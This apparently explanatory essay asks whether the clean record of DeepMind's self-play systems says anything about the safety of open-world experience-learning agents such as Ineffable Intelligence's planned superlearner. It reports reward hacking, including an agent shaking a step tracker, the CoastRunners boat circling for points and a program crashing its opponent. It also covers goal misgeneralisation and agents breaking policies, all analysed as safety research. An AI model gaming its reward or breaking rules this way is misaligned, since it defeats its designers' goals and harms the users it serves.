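# Whether the safety record of AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof carries over to open-world agents

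## How self-play systems learn and what is claimed from their record

DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, built AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, in March 2016. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in 2017. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together achieved a silver-medal score on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. All three systems gained much of their strength through experience-driven learning, in which a system learns mainly from the results of its own actions rather than from human examples.

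AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof have had no known alignment failures, meaning harmful or unwanted behaviour caused by what a system pursues rather than by a lack of skill. They also worked in closed domains, which have fixed rules, a fixed list of allowed actions and results decided by the rules. Some researchers now want to use the same kind of learning to build open-world agents, which act on computers, people or physical things and whose possible actions and effects nobody can list in advance. How much of the clean record carries over to these agents depends on what produced it, and working that out requires knowing how the programs learn.

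### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to favor those that earn more reward. The learning system is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The designers supply the reward function, the code or procedure that produces this number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

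Reward alone gives little guidance when it comes late. A chess game may run to eighty moves with the only reward at the end, so a player who loses learns that something went wrong without learning where. For this reason many reinforcement learning systems also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. The value of a situation is the expected sum

v = E[u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …]

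where u₁, u₂ and so on are the rewards of the coming steps, E is the average over the ways things may go, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In a board game every reward before the last move is zero and there is no need to discount, so the sum shrinks to one term and the value is the expected result. If a move takes the value from +0.5 to −0.5, it was probably a blunder, and the agent has that information at once instead of forty moves later.

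The designers fix the reward, but the agent learns the value function, which can be wrong. During play there is usually no reward to consult, so the agent relies on its learned estimate to choose moves.

### AlphaZero's training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that starts from random play, with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. It learns by self-play, which means playing against copies or earlier versions of itself.

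AlphaZero uses one neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs, written (p, v) = f_θ(s). The vector p gives a probability to each possible move, and the number v estimates how the game will end for the player to move. For chess, p has 4,672 entries, most of which correspond to illegal moves in any given position. The program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest.

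Before choosing a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation works down the tree, at every position picking a move that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that has a high probability in p, and that has led to good values so far. At the edge of the tree, the network estimates the value of the position, or the rules supply the score if the game is over. The program averages that figure into the record of each move on the path. It also adds random noise to the probabilities at the current position, so that the search looks at moves to which the network gives too low a probability.

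After 800 simulations the visits have piled up on some moves more than others. Their proportions form a new probability vector, π, which is usually a better guide than p because it draws on what happens several moves ahead. The program picks a move according to π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules give the final position a score z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. (Chess and shogi games that run past a maximum length count as draws.)

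Now the program has, for every position in the game, the network's two guesses and something better to compare each with. Training reduces the following quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the predicted result and the real one. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move won, the term is 0.64. If the player lost, it is 1.44. Over millions of positions, this pushes the predicted value v towards the average result.

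The second term, a cross-entropy, measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. Suppose there are three legal moves, the network gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search ended with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The term is then about 1.18. If the network matched the search exactly, it would fall to 0.80, the minimum for these search probabilities. Training therefore teaches the network to predict immediately the probabilities that previously took 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from that better prediction.

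In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and c is a small constant. This term keeps the parameters from growing large, a standard way to avoid overfitting to recent games. The program then plays its next games with the updated network, and the loop repeats.

Early in training, the network's value estimates are uninformative and its games are close to random. But even random games end, and the rules determine the correct result, so the estimates become accurate first for positions near the end and then for earlier ones. Everything AlphaZero learns about good play comes from those results. The loss includes no human games and no measure of style or margin of victory. The outcome z is +1 for any win, however narrow.

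The chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 world-champion chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

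### From AlphaGo to AlphaProof

AlphaZero is the third of a series in which each program took something away from its predecessor or added something to it.

- AlphaGo learned first from human expert games and then from self-play. It used one network to pick moves and another to evaluate positions, as the abstract of *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) sets out.
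- AlphaGo Zero removed the human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that it also merged the two networks and dropped "rollouts", fast random games that other Go programs used to guess the winner. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.
- AlphaZero removed what was special to Go. The earlier programs had exploited the fact that a Go position means the same when rotated or reflected, which is untrue of chess. AlphaZero also allowed for draws and used almost identical settings for all three games.
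- MuZero removed the rules from the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had the program learn its own model of how play unfolds and search with that. They added 57 Atari video games, in which points arrive during play.
- AlphaProof replaced the board with Lean, a formal verifier (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules), and brought human material back: Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, first trained its network on about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of code and mathematical text.

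According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, AlphaZero was the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. This generality has limits. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules for planning, but it still trained on real games, whose results and points were correct. AlphaProof's network learned from human text and proofs before reinforcement learning began. Of the three programs in the opening paragraph, only AlphaZero learned from self-play alone.

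### Two readings of the record

One reassuring reading of this record is that learning from experience yields systems that do what their designers set them to do. The engineers gave AlphaZero a single objective and tens of millions of practice games, and it went from random moves to superhuman play without drifting towards another aim. A common worry about reinforcement learning is that strong pressure to raise a score will bring out behaviour nobody asked for. The pressure on AlphaZero was extreme, and it found strategies that no human had taught it, but those strategies still served the aim of winning. On this reading, a learner that imitates nobody also has no human dishonesty to absorb.

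Hardly anyone argues in print that the safety record of these systems carries over to open-world agents. The writers who come closest make narrower claims. Silver and Hassabis wrote in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's creative moves gave them confidence that AI would be "a multiplier for human ingenuity". They were inferring a general benefit from the system's record, but they had its ability in mind, not its safety. Hubert and colleagues say that people can trust the outputs of systems like AlphaProof, but they credit the formal verification, not the learning. Mostly, writers imply the broader claim by opening proposals for agents in other settings with lists of successes in games.

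Sceptics take the same record as evidence about the domain. They argue that the rules settled the reward and the program could affect only the game, so nothing could go wrong. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of a hypothetical "brain-like" AI that would learn by reinforcement, defends this view. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he observes that impressive feats do not happen by chance, so something must explain how a system finds the actions that achieve them. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. A system may imitate skilled humans, or it may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism.

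Byrnes classes reinforcement learning and planning algorithms as consequentialist. Their purpose is to "find actions that maximize an objective, by any means available", and he concludes that they are ruthless by default unless programmers find a way to prevent it, which he believes nobody has done yet. He accepts ruthless systems for playing chess, but if a system's aim is for a human to be happy, forcibly drugging the human becomes a candidate plan.

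AlphaZero's design fits this description well. In chess, it could choose only the legal moves from a vector of 4,672, so it had no way to drug its opponent. If Byrnes is right, AlphaZero behaved well for the same reason that it won. It pursued one result and was completely indifferent to everything else, in an environment where nothing else was at stake.

Byrnes's essay is an imagined dialogue, and its evidence is thin. He appeals to the experience of people who built such agents in the 2010s and to a 2020 DeepMind article on specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not want. His argument depends mostly on the division into two explanations, which may be too simple. A commenter objected that a language model further trained with reinforcement learning might pursue outcomes and still keep human-like goals, because it was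 first trained to imitate humans. Byrnes replied that if such a system went on making discoveries for long enough, selection by results would dilute the human influence until little remained. AlphaProof also combines human pretraining with reinforcement learning, but it spent its training on formal proofs, where human-like goals would not be visible.

The developers' own explanations lend the sceptics some support. Hubert and colleagues attribute the power of the AlphaZero family to interaction at scale with "a verifiable environment". Schrittwieser and colleagues observed in 2019 that planning programs relied on known rules or an accurate simulator, which prevented their direct use in robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants. Both statements concern the systems' capabilities rather than their behaviour. They do not establish that the domain also explains the good behaviour,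 but its large contribution to the systems' skill makes that explanation at least plausible.

### The "era of experience" and Ineffable Intelligence

Two advocates of the method state that limit most plainly: David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and its successors, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) divides the recent history of AI into three periods. In the "era of simulation", reinforcement learning mastered tasks that a simulator could represent, from backgammon and Go to the video game StarCraft II. In the "era of human data", large language models gained breadth by learning from human text but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect an "era of experience" to combine that breadth with the ability to discover knowledge.

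Silver and Sutton argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that a system that learns from human judgement cannot find strategies its judges fail to appreciate. They propose that agents learn instead from the consequences of their actions. Such agents would learn from streams of experience lasting months or years, act through computers and laboratory equipment as well as conversation, and plan with a learned model of the world that predicts the effects of their actions. Their rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they come from measurements of the environment. A health assistant might draw its reward from heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent working on global warming from carbon dioxide levels. Because a single fixed measurement would be a poor guide to what a user wants, Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could select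 and combine signals to suit the user's goal, and adjust the mix over time in response to the user's feedback.

Silver and Sutton also concede that the agents of the simulation era "did not leap the gap" to reality. They use "simulation" to mean closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and "reality" to mean open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined. The concession is about ability, but if AlphaZero's successors never worked as general agents in the open world, they also have no safety record there, and their clean record covers only closed problems. The essay's list of earlier successes does include two that involve physical things, a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube and the cooling of data centres. But it classes them among tasks that a simulator with a clear reward could represent.

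The essay does not use the good conduct of the game-playing programs as an argument for safety. It discusses both risks and safety benefits, and it attributes the benefits mainly to an agent's ability to adapt and people's ability to correct its reward. It also acknowledges that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a separate reply, Byrnes calls the proposal's technical alignment problem unsolved.

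Silver has since founded a London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, to act on the idea. He left Google DeepMind and became a director of the company in January 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* quotes his goal as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April the company raised 1.1 billion dollars at a valuation of 5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe to date, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Kahn reported on 7 September that six people had joined with the title of cofounder. Four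 are former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's, and one of those, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning.

The fullest description of the plan is *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia Capital, which co-led the funding round and so has a stake in the company. They describe a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." They present AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof as its predecessors, although AlphaProof used both pre-training and imitation. They add that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests a constructed environment, at least at first. They do not say how closed that world will be, what will supply the reward in it, or when the agent would leave it.

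The decision to train without human data matters to the dispute. Byrnes grants that present language models are not ruthless, and he attributes this to the fact that they imitate humans, who mostly are not ruthless either. A superlearner built to Sequoia's description would not imitate humans. AlphaZero did not either, but the superlearner's makers intend it for far more than board games.

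## What a record without failures can show

AlphaZero's clean record is a reason to trust a system like Ineffable Intelligence's superlearner only if we would be less likely to see that record if such a system were unsafe. Similarly, a silent smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire if the alarm works, but not if it has no battery.

### Two hypotheses and one clean record

Take two hypotheses about systems that learn mainly from reward. On the goal-keeping hypothesis, they tend to keep to the goal their designers intended. On the indifference hypothesis, which is close to Byrnes's view, they are indifferent to everything but reward. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising belief in the two after seeing a clean record:

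P(goal-keeping | clean) / P(indifference | clean) = [P(goal-keeping) / P(indifference)] × [P(clean | goal-keeping) / P(clean | indifference)]

The last fraction is the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the record is under each hypothesis. The record affects the result only through this fraction.

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose the two hypotheses start at even odds. Very little can go wrong in a board game under either hypothesis, so suppose a clean record has probability 0.99 under goal-keeping and 0.97 under indifference. The Bayes factor is 1.02, and belief in goal-keeping rises from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97), or 50.5%. In a setting where an indifferent system would have real opportunities to misbehave, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.3. The Bayes factor is then 3, and belief rises from 50% to 75%. A reader who started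 at 10% would end at 10.2% after the board game and 25% after the second setting.

Most of the difference comes from the probability of a record without failures under indifference, which fell from 0.97 in the board game to 0.3. Anyone who finds AlphaZero's record reassuring therefore has to explain how AlphaZero would have misbehaved if it had been indifferent to everything but winning. A failure in the board game would have tripled the odds on indifference, since its probability was 0.03 under indifference and 0.01 under goal-keeping, but a failure was unlikely under either hypothesis.

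### Ten similar systems

Clean records from more systems should strengthen the evidence, and if the records are independent, their Bayes factors multiply. Ten board-game programs, each with a factor of 1.02, give a combined factor of about 1.23, which raises belief in goal-keeping from 50% to 55%. It would take 54 such programs to match the one clean record from the revealing setting.

Even 55% is too high, because the records are not independent. If one indifferent program caused no trouble because its domain gave it no way to, the next program in a similar domain will cause none for the same reason. If the ten records were bound to agree, they count as one and belief stays at 50.5%. If they are worth three independent records, belief reaches 51.5%.

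DeepMind's AlphaProof and game programs all combine search with a learned network. Silver worked on all of them, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*. At Ineffable Intelligence, three of the six new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the 2019 StarCraft II program, according to Kahn. Shared methods make the old record more relevant to the new company's systems, because if something in the method kept AlphaZero from misbehaving, its successors may inherit it. But shared methods also mean that even a long list of programs provides few independent observations.

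### Zero failures in n trials

Counting games instead of programs gives a far larger number, and statisticians have a simple rule for long runs without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. If an event has probability p in each trial, then n independent trials will all pass without it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the smaller this number. The highest risk still compatible with the record, allowing a 5% error, is the value of p that solves

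(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. The approximation is good for n above 30, and even at n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with an exact figure of 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations that had reported no deaths or lost limbs from injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

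For AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof, n = 3 and the exact formula gives 63%, so their joint record rules out almost nothing. For the 44 million games that AlphaZero played against itself at chess, the bound is about one in 15 million. Both figures come from clean records, and they differ because p stands for different things. In the calculation with games, it is the chance that something goes wrong in one more game of the same sort. (Even there the bound is only rough, because successive versions of a single network played the games and they were not independent.)

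The derivation uses one p for all n trials, so the bound holds only for trials of the same kind. If a surgeon has done a thousand gallbladder operations safely but no heart transplants, that record puts no limit on the risk of a transplant, which has its own p. An AlphaZero-like learner with access to a company's computers also has its own p, and n for that case is 0. Since (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 whatever p is, the formula doesn't rule out any value of p.

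Recent work on testing AI systems has found the same limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a method for deciding when testers may stop, by bounding the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure they have not yet seen. The bound has to depend on the test data. Without assumptions about the inputs, a bound fixed in advance would be 1, because the unseen failures could always be numerous and individually too rare for testing to find. The method can still be used when test inputs differ from those in real use, but only if the testers know how they differ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in use from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those the system will meet, and passing must reflect a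 property that extends beyond the particular test items. AlphaZero has played enough games to meet the first requirement for chess. Those games do not represent the work of an open-world agent, and whether the results extend beyond chess is the point in dispute.

A record of zero failures is also hard to interpret without the number of independent trials behind it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero or near-zero results that AI developers had reported and found that some counted repeated attempts at a single task, while others counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. Neither count gives the number of independent trials, and a reported "0%" does not necessarily mean that no failures occurred. The claim that AlphaZero has no known alignment failures is even less precise, because it comes with no count of the games inspected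 and no definition of a failure.

The upper bound is also not an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% bound in further calculations as a precaution can backfire. It recommends a prior probability distribution based on everything known about the case, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can conflict. For ten systems with no failures, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 8.3%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 4.5%. With so few systems, knowledge of how the programs work should carry more weight than the count.

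### Tests that could have failed

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have found it false if it were false. She builds her account of statistics around this requirement, which she calls "severity", a word she takes from Karl Popper. Agreement between the claim and the data is not enough. When a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test" in *How My Book Begins* (2019).

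In the illustrative figures, a board game would expose an indifferent learner 3% of the time, and the revealing setting would do so 70% of the time. Mayo writes in *Statistical science and philosophy of science where should they meet* (2014) that if a procedure had little ability to find flaws, "finding none would scarcely count". By that standard, the board game has hardly tested the claim that such learners keep to the intended goal.

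Mayo criticizes tests that rely on Bayes factors, partly because a Bayes factor depends only on the data that occurred, whereas she also wants to know how the method would have behaved had the data come out differently. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, reply that Bayesians can account for severity too, through the value a test can be expected to have before anyone sees the result. They measure this value by the average size of the logarithm of the Bayes factor over the possible outcomes. With the figures above and natural logarithms, it is about 0.04 for the board game and 1.44 for the revealing setting, 34 times as much. By both Mayo's standard and theirs, a clean record at chess is a weak test of what a learner pursues.

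Her other objection is more serious for the calculation. Two rival hypotheses may not cover all the possibilities, so the evidence can strongly favour one over the other even when both are wrong. In an example she takes from van Dongen and colleagues, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so counts overwhelmingly in favour of "90% of swans are white", but it does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% are white.

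A third hypothesis is that a learner pursues something that coincides with the designers' goal in the situations it has met but departs from it in others. Suppose each of the three hypotheses starts at one third, and a clean record in the revealing setting has probability 0.9 under goal-keeping, 0.3 under indifference and 0.9 under this partial match. After a clean record, goal-keeping and the partial match both rise to 43%. The record is evidence against indifference, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two.

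### Three kinds of failure

A test can be good at detecting one kind of alignment failure and useless for another, so it helps to ask whether a board game could have revealed each kind.

Reward hacking is possible only when an agent can earn reward without doing what its designers want. AlphaZero's designers wanted it to win at chess, and the rules define winning, so a legal win cannot be a hack. That leaves only bugs in the software that runs the game. An evolutionary algorithm, which breeds programs by selecting the best scorers, once found such a bug in a version of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. Its program requested moves so far away that the opposing program crashed, and it won by default. A board game can therefore reveal reward hacking only if its software has a bug to exploit. A reader commenting on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes's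 reply to Silver and Sutton, observed that successes like AlphaZero came in domains where it was easy to make an unhackable environment.

Goal misgeneralisation is the pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations despite a correct reward in training. It shows only when the intended and unintended goals call for different actions. Chess constantly produces new positions, but *Chess bots do not have goals*, an online essay, points out that many possible goals look like "trying to win" when only legal chess moves are available, and that few of them would still look like that in the real world. Researchers have found defects in strong Go programs when play reaches unfamiliar positions, but such a defect appears as a lost game, so it is hard to distinguish from a lack of skill. The essay uses its argument against people who fear that a chess program let loose in the world would go on trying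 to win at any cost. The argument works equally well against people who expect the program to remain harmless, since chess gives no information about which of the many goals it would turn out to have.

AlphaZero can choose only legal chess moves, so its record cannot contain violations. Blocking an action also keeps it out of a record of completed actions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured attempted and completed violations in separate experimental conditions. In one set of scenarios, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%, so counting only completed violations would have understated by half how often the model attempted them.

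Chess also differs from office work in that a chess program cannot win by breaking the rules. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. The agents broke that policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. A clean record there would be some evidence that an agent follows rules, because agents could break them and still succeed, and often did.

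### What gets published

The published record is also selective. Developers who catch an agent exploiting a bug usually fix the bug and train again, which Byrnes expects to keep working in the near term. Their papers describe the version that worked. Mayo uses the term "biasing selection effects" for cases where the way people choose data or hypotheses undermines a test's severity or makes that severity impossible to assess.

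Repairing failures before publication can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. In the revealing setting, a clean record had probability 0.9 under goal-keeping and 0.3 under indifference. If developers find and repair nine in ten failures before they publish, those probabilities become 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93. Belief in goal-keeping then reaches 51.6% instead of 75%. There is no sign that DeepMind concealed bad behaviour in AlphaZero, but ordinary engineering is enough to produce a clean final version whichever hypothesis is true.

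The record also leaves out programs that never became famous. People discuss AlphaZero because it beat Stockfish, and a program that had found a way to collect reward without playing well would have lost and received little attention. The commenter on Byrnes's post suspected that reward hacking generally keeps systems from performing well, and that developers may have to solve much of the problem before reinforcement learning can reach extreme ability. If so, great ability would itself be some evidence against reward hacking. Byrnes disagreed, pointing out that reward hacking can occur alongside great competence, and gave humans inventing video games as an example.

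Selection also distorts the sceptics' evidence. Researchers have compiled long lists of reward hacking cases, but these lists leave out agents that behaved as intended. They show that reward hacking happens, but not how often. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a register of training runs that included the ones developers repaired or abandoned.

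## Rewards that state the goal and rewards that stand in for it

AlphaZero had no way to hack its reward, short of a software bug, because it was rewarded for winning legally, which was exactly what its designers wanted. Few rewards match the goal this exactly. At the end of a game of Go, a short program counts each side's stones and the empty points they surround, adds a fixed number of points to White's total to compensate for moving second, and compares the sums. Any correct program will give the same result. The calculation doesn't depend on a sensor that could misread or a judge the player could fool.

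DeepMind wanted a program that wins, so a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss states its goal exactly. Had the team wanted attractive games, or a patient partner for beginners, the same reward would have been a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of the designers' goal. Whether a reward is exact therefore depends on the designers' purpose as well as the code.

Outside games, designers usually have several aims that conflict, and some of them are hard to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a video recommendation system. Its engineers may care about users' well-being, but they reward clicks and viewing time because they can measure those.

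### A fitness coach and a paint shaker

The fitness agent that Silver and Sutton propose would get its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. These signals measure the effects of the agent's advice, but they don't measure fitness exactly. Byrnes points out in his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that if "steps taken" means steps registered on a wearable tracker, the agent could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker.

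Simple numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose the agent has ten units of effort. Each unit it spends on getting the user to exercise adds 1 to health and 1 to the step count, while each unit spent on shaking the tracker adds 3 to the count and nothing to health. If s is the number of units spent on shaking, then

reward = (10 − s) + 3s = 10 + 2s
health = 10 − s

| Exercise | Shaking | Reward (steps) | Health |
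|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Each unit moved from exercise to shaking the tracker raises the reward by 2 and lowers health by 1. Shaking the tracker all day gives the highest reward but leaves the user no fitter.

Suppose the agent's skill at shaking varies, and let k be the number of steps that one unit of shaking adds, so that k = 3 in the table. When k is below 1, the agent earns most by spending all ten units on exercise, which gives a reward of 10 and health of 10. Once k passes 1, it earns most by spending all ten on shaking, and health drops to 0. At k = 1.1 the reward is 11, so an engineer who watched only the reward would see a slight improvement even though the product had stopped working.

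More capability makes the result worse here because it improves the shaking. If the agent instead became a better coach, so that a unit of exercise gave four steps and four units of health, coaching would earn more reward than shaking with k = 3. The outcome depends on which way of earning reward improves faster, and the designers may not know that the unintended one exists.

A richer reward can close a particular loophole. Suppose the agent also earns w points for each beat per minute that the user's resting heart rate falls, and a unit of exercise lowers it by one. Exercise now earns 1 + w points per unit and shaking the tracker still earns 3, so coaching the user to exercise is the best plan if w is above 2. But an agent that straps the tracker to a keen runner gets better readings for steps, heart rate and sleep. Byrnes expects agents to find similar exploits whatever signals the designers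 add, and he invites Silver to write down a reward function so that he can say how an agent would game it.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked under what conditions improving a proxy can never make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) what it earns under the proxy. Given a set of possible policies, the two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

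J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the set one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. For example, step count ranks all-day shaking above all-day exercise (30 against 10), while health ranks it below (0 against 10). If the set contains no such pair, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable. A proxy can give equal scores to two policies of different worth and still be unhackable.

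Their example is a robot that cleans some of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because whenever one choice of rooms scores higher than another, it is worth at least as much. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth twice as much. The rooms' exact values also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less.

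In these examples the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Learning agents usually choose actions with some probability, and this makes the safe-looking proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, even though the second earns more true reward.

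Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Their Theorem 1 covers any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where action probabilities can shift slightly in every direction. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all the policies identically.

The proof rests on a fact about total reward. For each state s and action a, let F(s,a) be the number of times a policy can expect to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. Then

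J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a)

where R is the reward function and the sum runs over all states and actions. If the visit counts F are the coordinates of a point, each policy is a point and each reward function has one direction in which J rises fastest. Two reward functions with the same direction rank all policies alike. If the directions differ, some small step raises one total and lowers the other, and an open set always has room for that step. Restricting attention to policies that already score almost perfectly on the proxy doesn't help, because such a set still contains an open region. Nor does requiring the agent to be nearly deterministic.

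Go falls under the theorem's exception because its reward and its goal are the same function. But Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward for one narrow task is also a proxy for everything people value, and they conclude that this pair will be hackable. A chess program avoids the problem because its moves affect nothing people value except winning. The full value of a policy is then the value of winning plus a constant, which ranks policies just as winning does. If an agent can spend money or send messages, its actions affect other things people value, so the added term varies with the policy and the two rankings can differ.

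The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, an environment in which every state is reachable, and rewards that depend on the current state and action rather than on the history. It makes no other assumption about how the environment works, so a closed domain gives no protection against a proxy. If the set of policies is finite, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks policies exactly as the true reward does nor scores them all the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a missing condition in that second proof (the visit counts must not all lie on one line) and extended the analysis to agents that plan with a learned world model, as Silver and Sutton propose. For these agents, even an exact reward may not be enough, because errors in the model can make a worse plan look better, and restricting the agent to finitely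 many policies no longer guarantees that the problem can be avoided.

None of this shows that training will find the policies on which the rewards disagree. The definition counts disagreements of any size, including harmless ones. Skalse and colleagues note that a dish-washing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would be enormously valuable but earn no dish-washing reward, and nobody should worry that it will discover how to do this while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that developers, with some care, have usually been able to avoid hacking in practice.

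A looser definition comes closer to what an engineer would want to know. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy. It then counts the proxy as hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the test as

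J(best policy for the proxy) < J(base policy)

with J measured by the true reward. Suppose the user gets four units of exercise without any coach. With k = 0.5, the best policy for steps gives ten units, so the proxy passes. With k = 3 it gives none, and the proxy fails. The definition of Skalse and colleagues condemns the step count in both cases. Even at k = 0.5, ten units of shaking yield 5 steps and no health, against 4 steps and 4 units of health for someone who exercises a little and then rests. Their theorem therefore says little about how often proxies fail in practice, which is a question for experiments.

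### A boat race and a score

The best-known case comes from a closed domain. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing.

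The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

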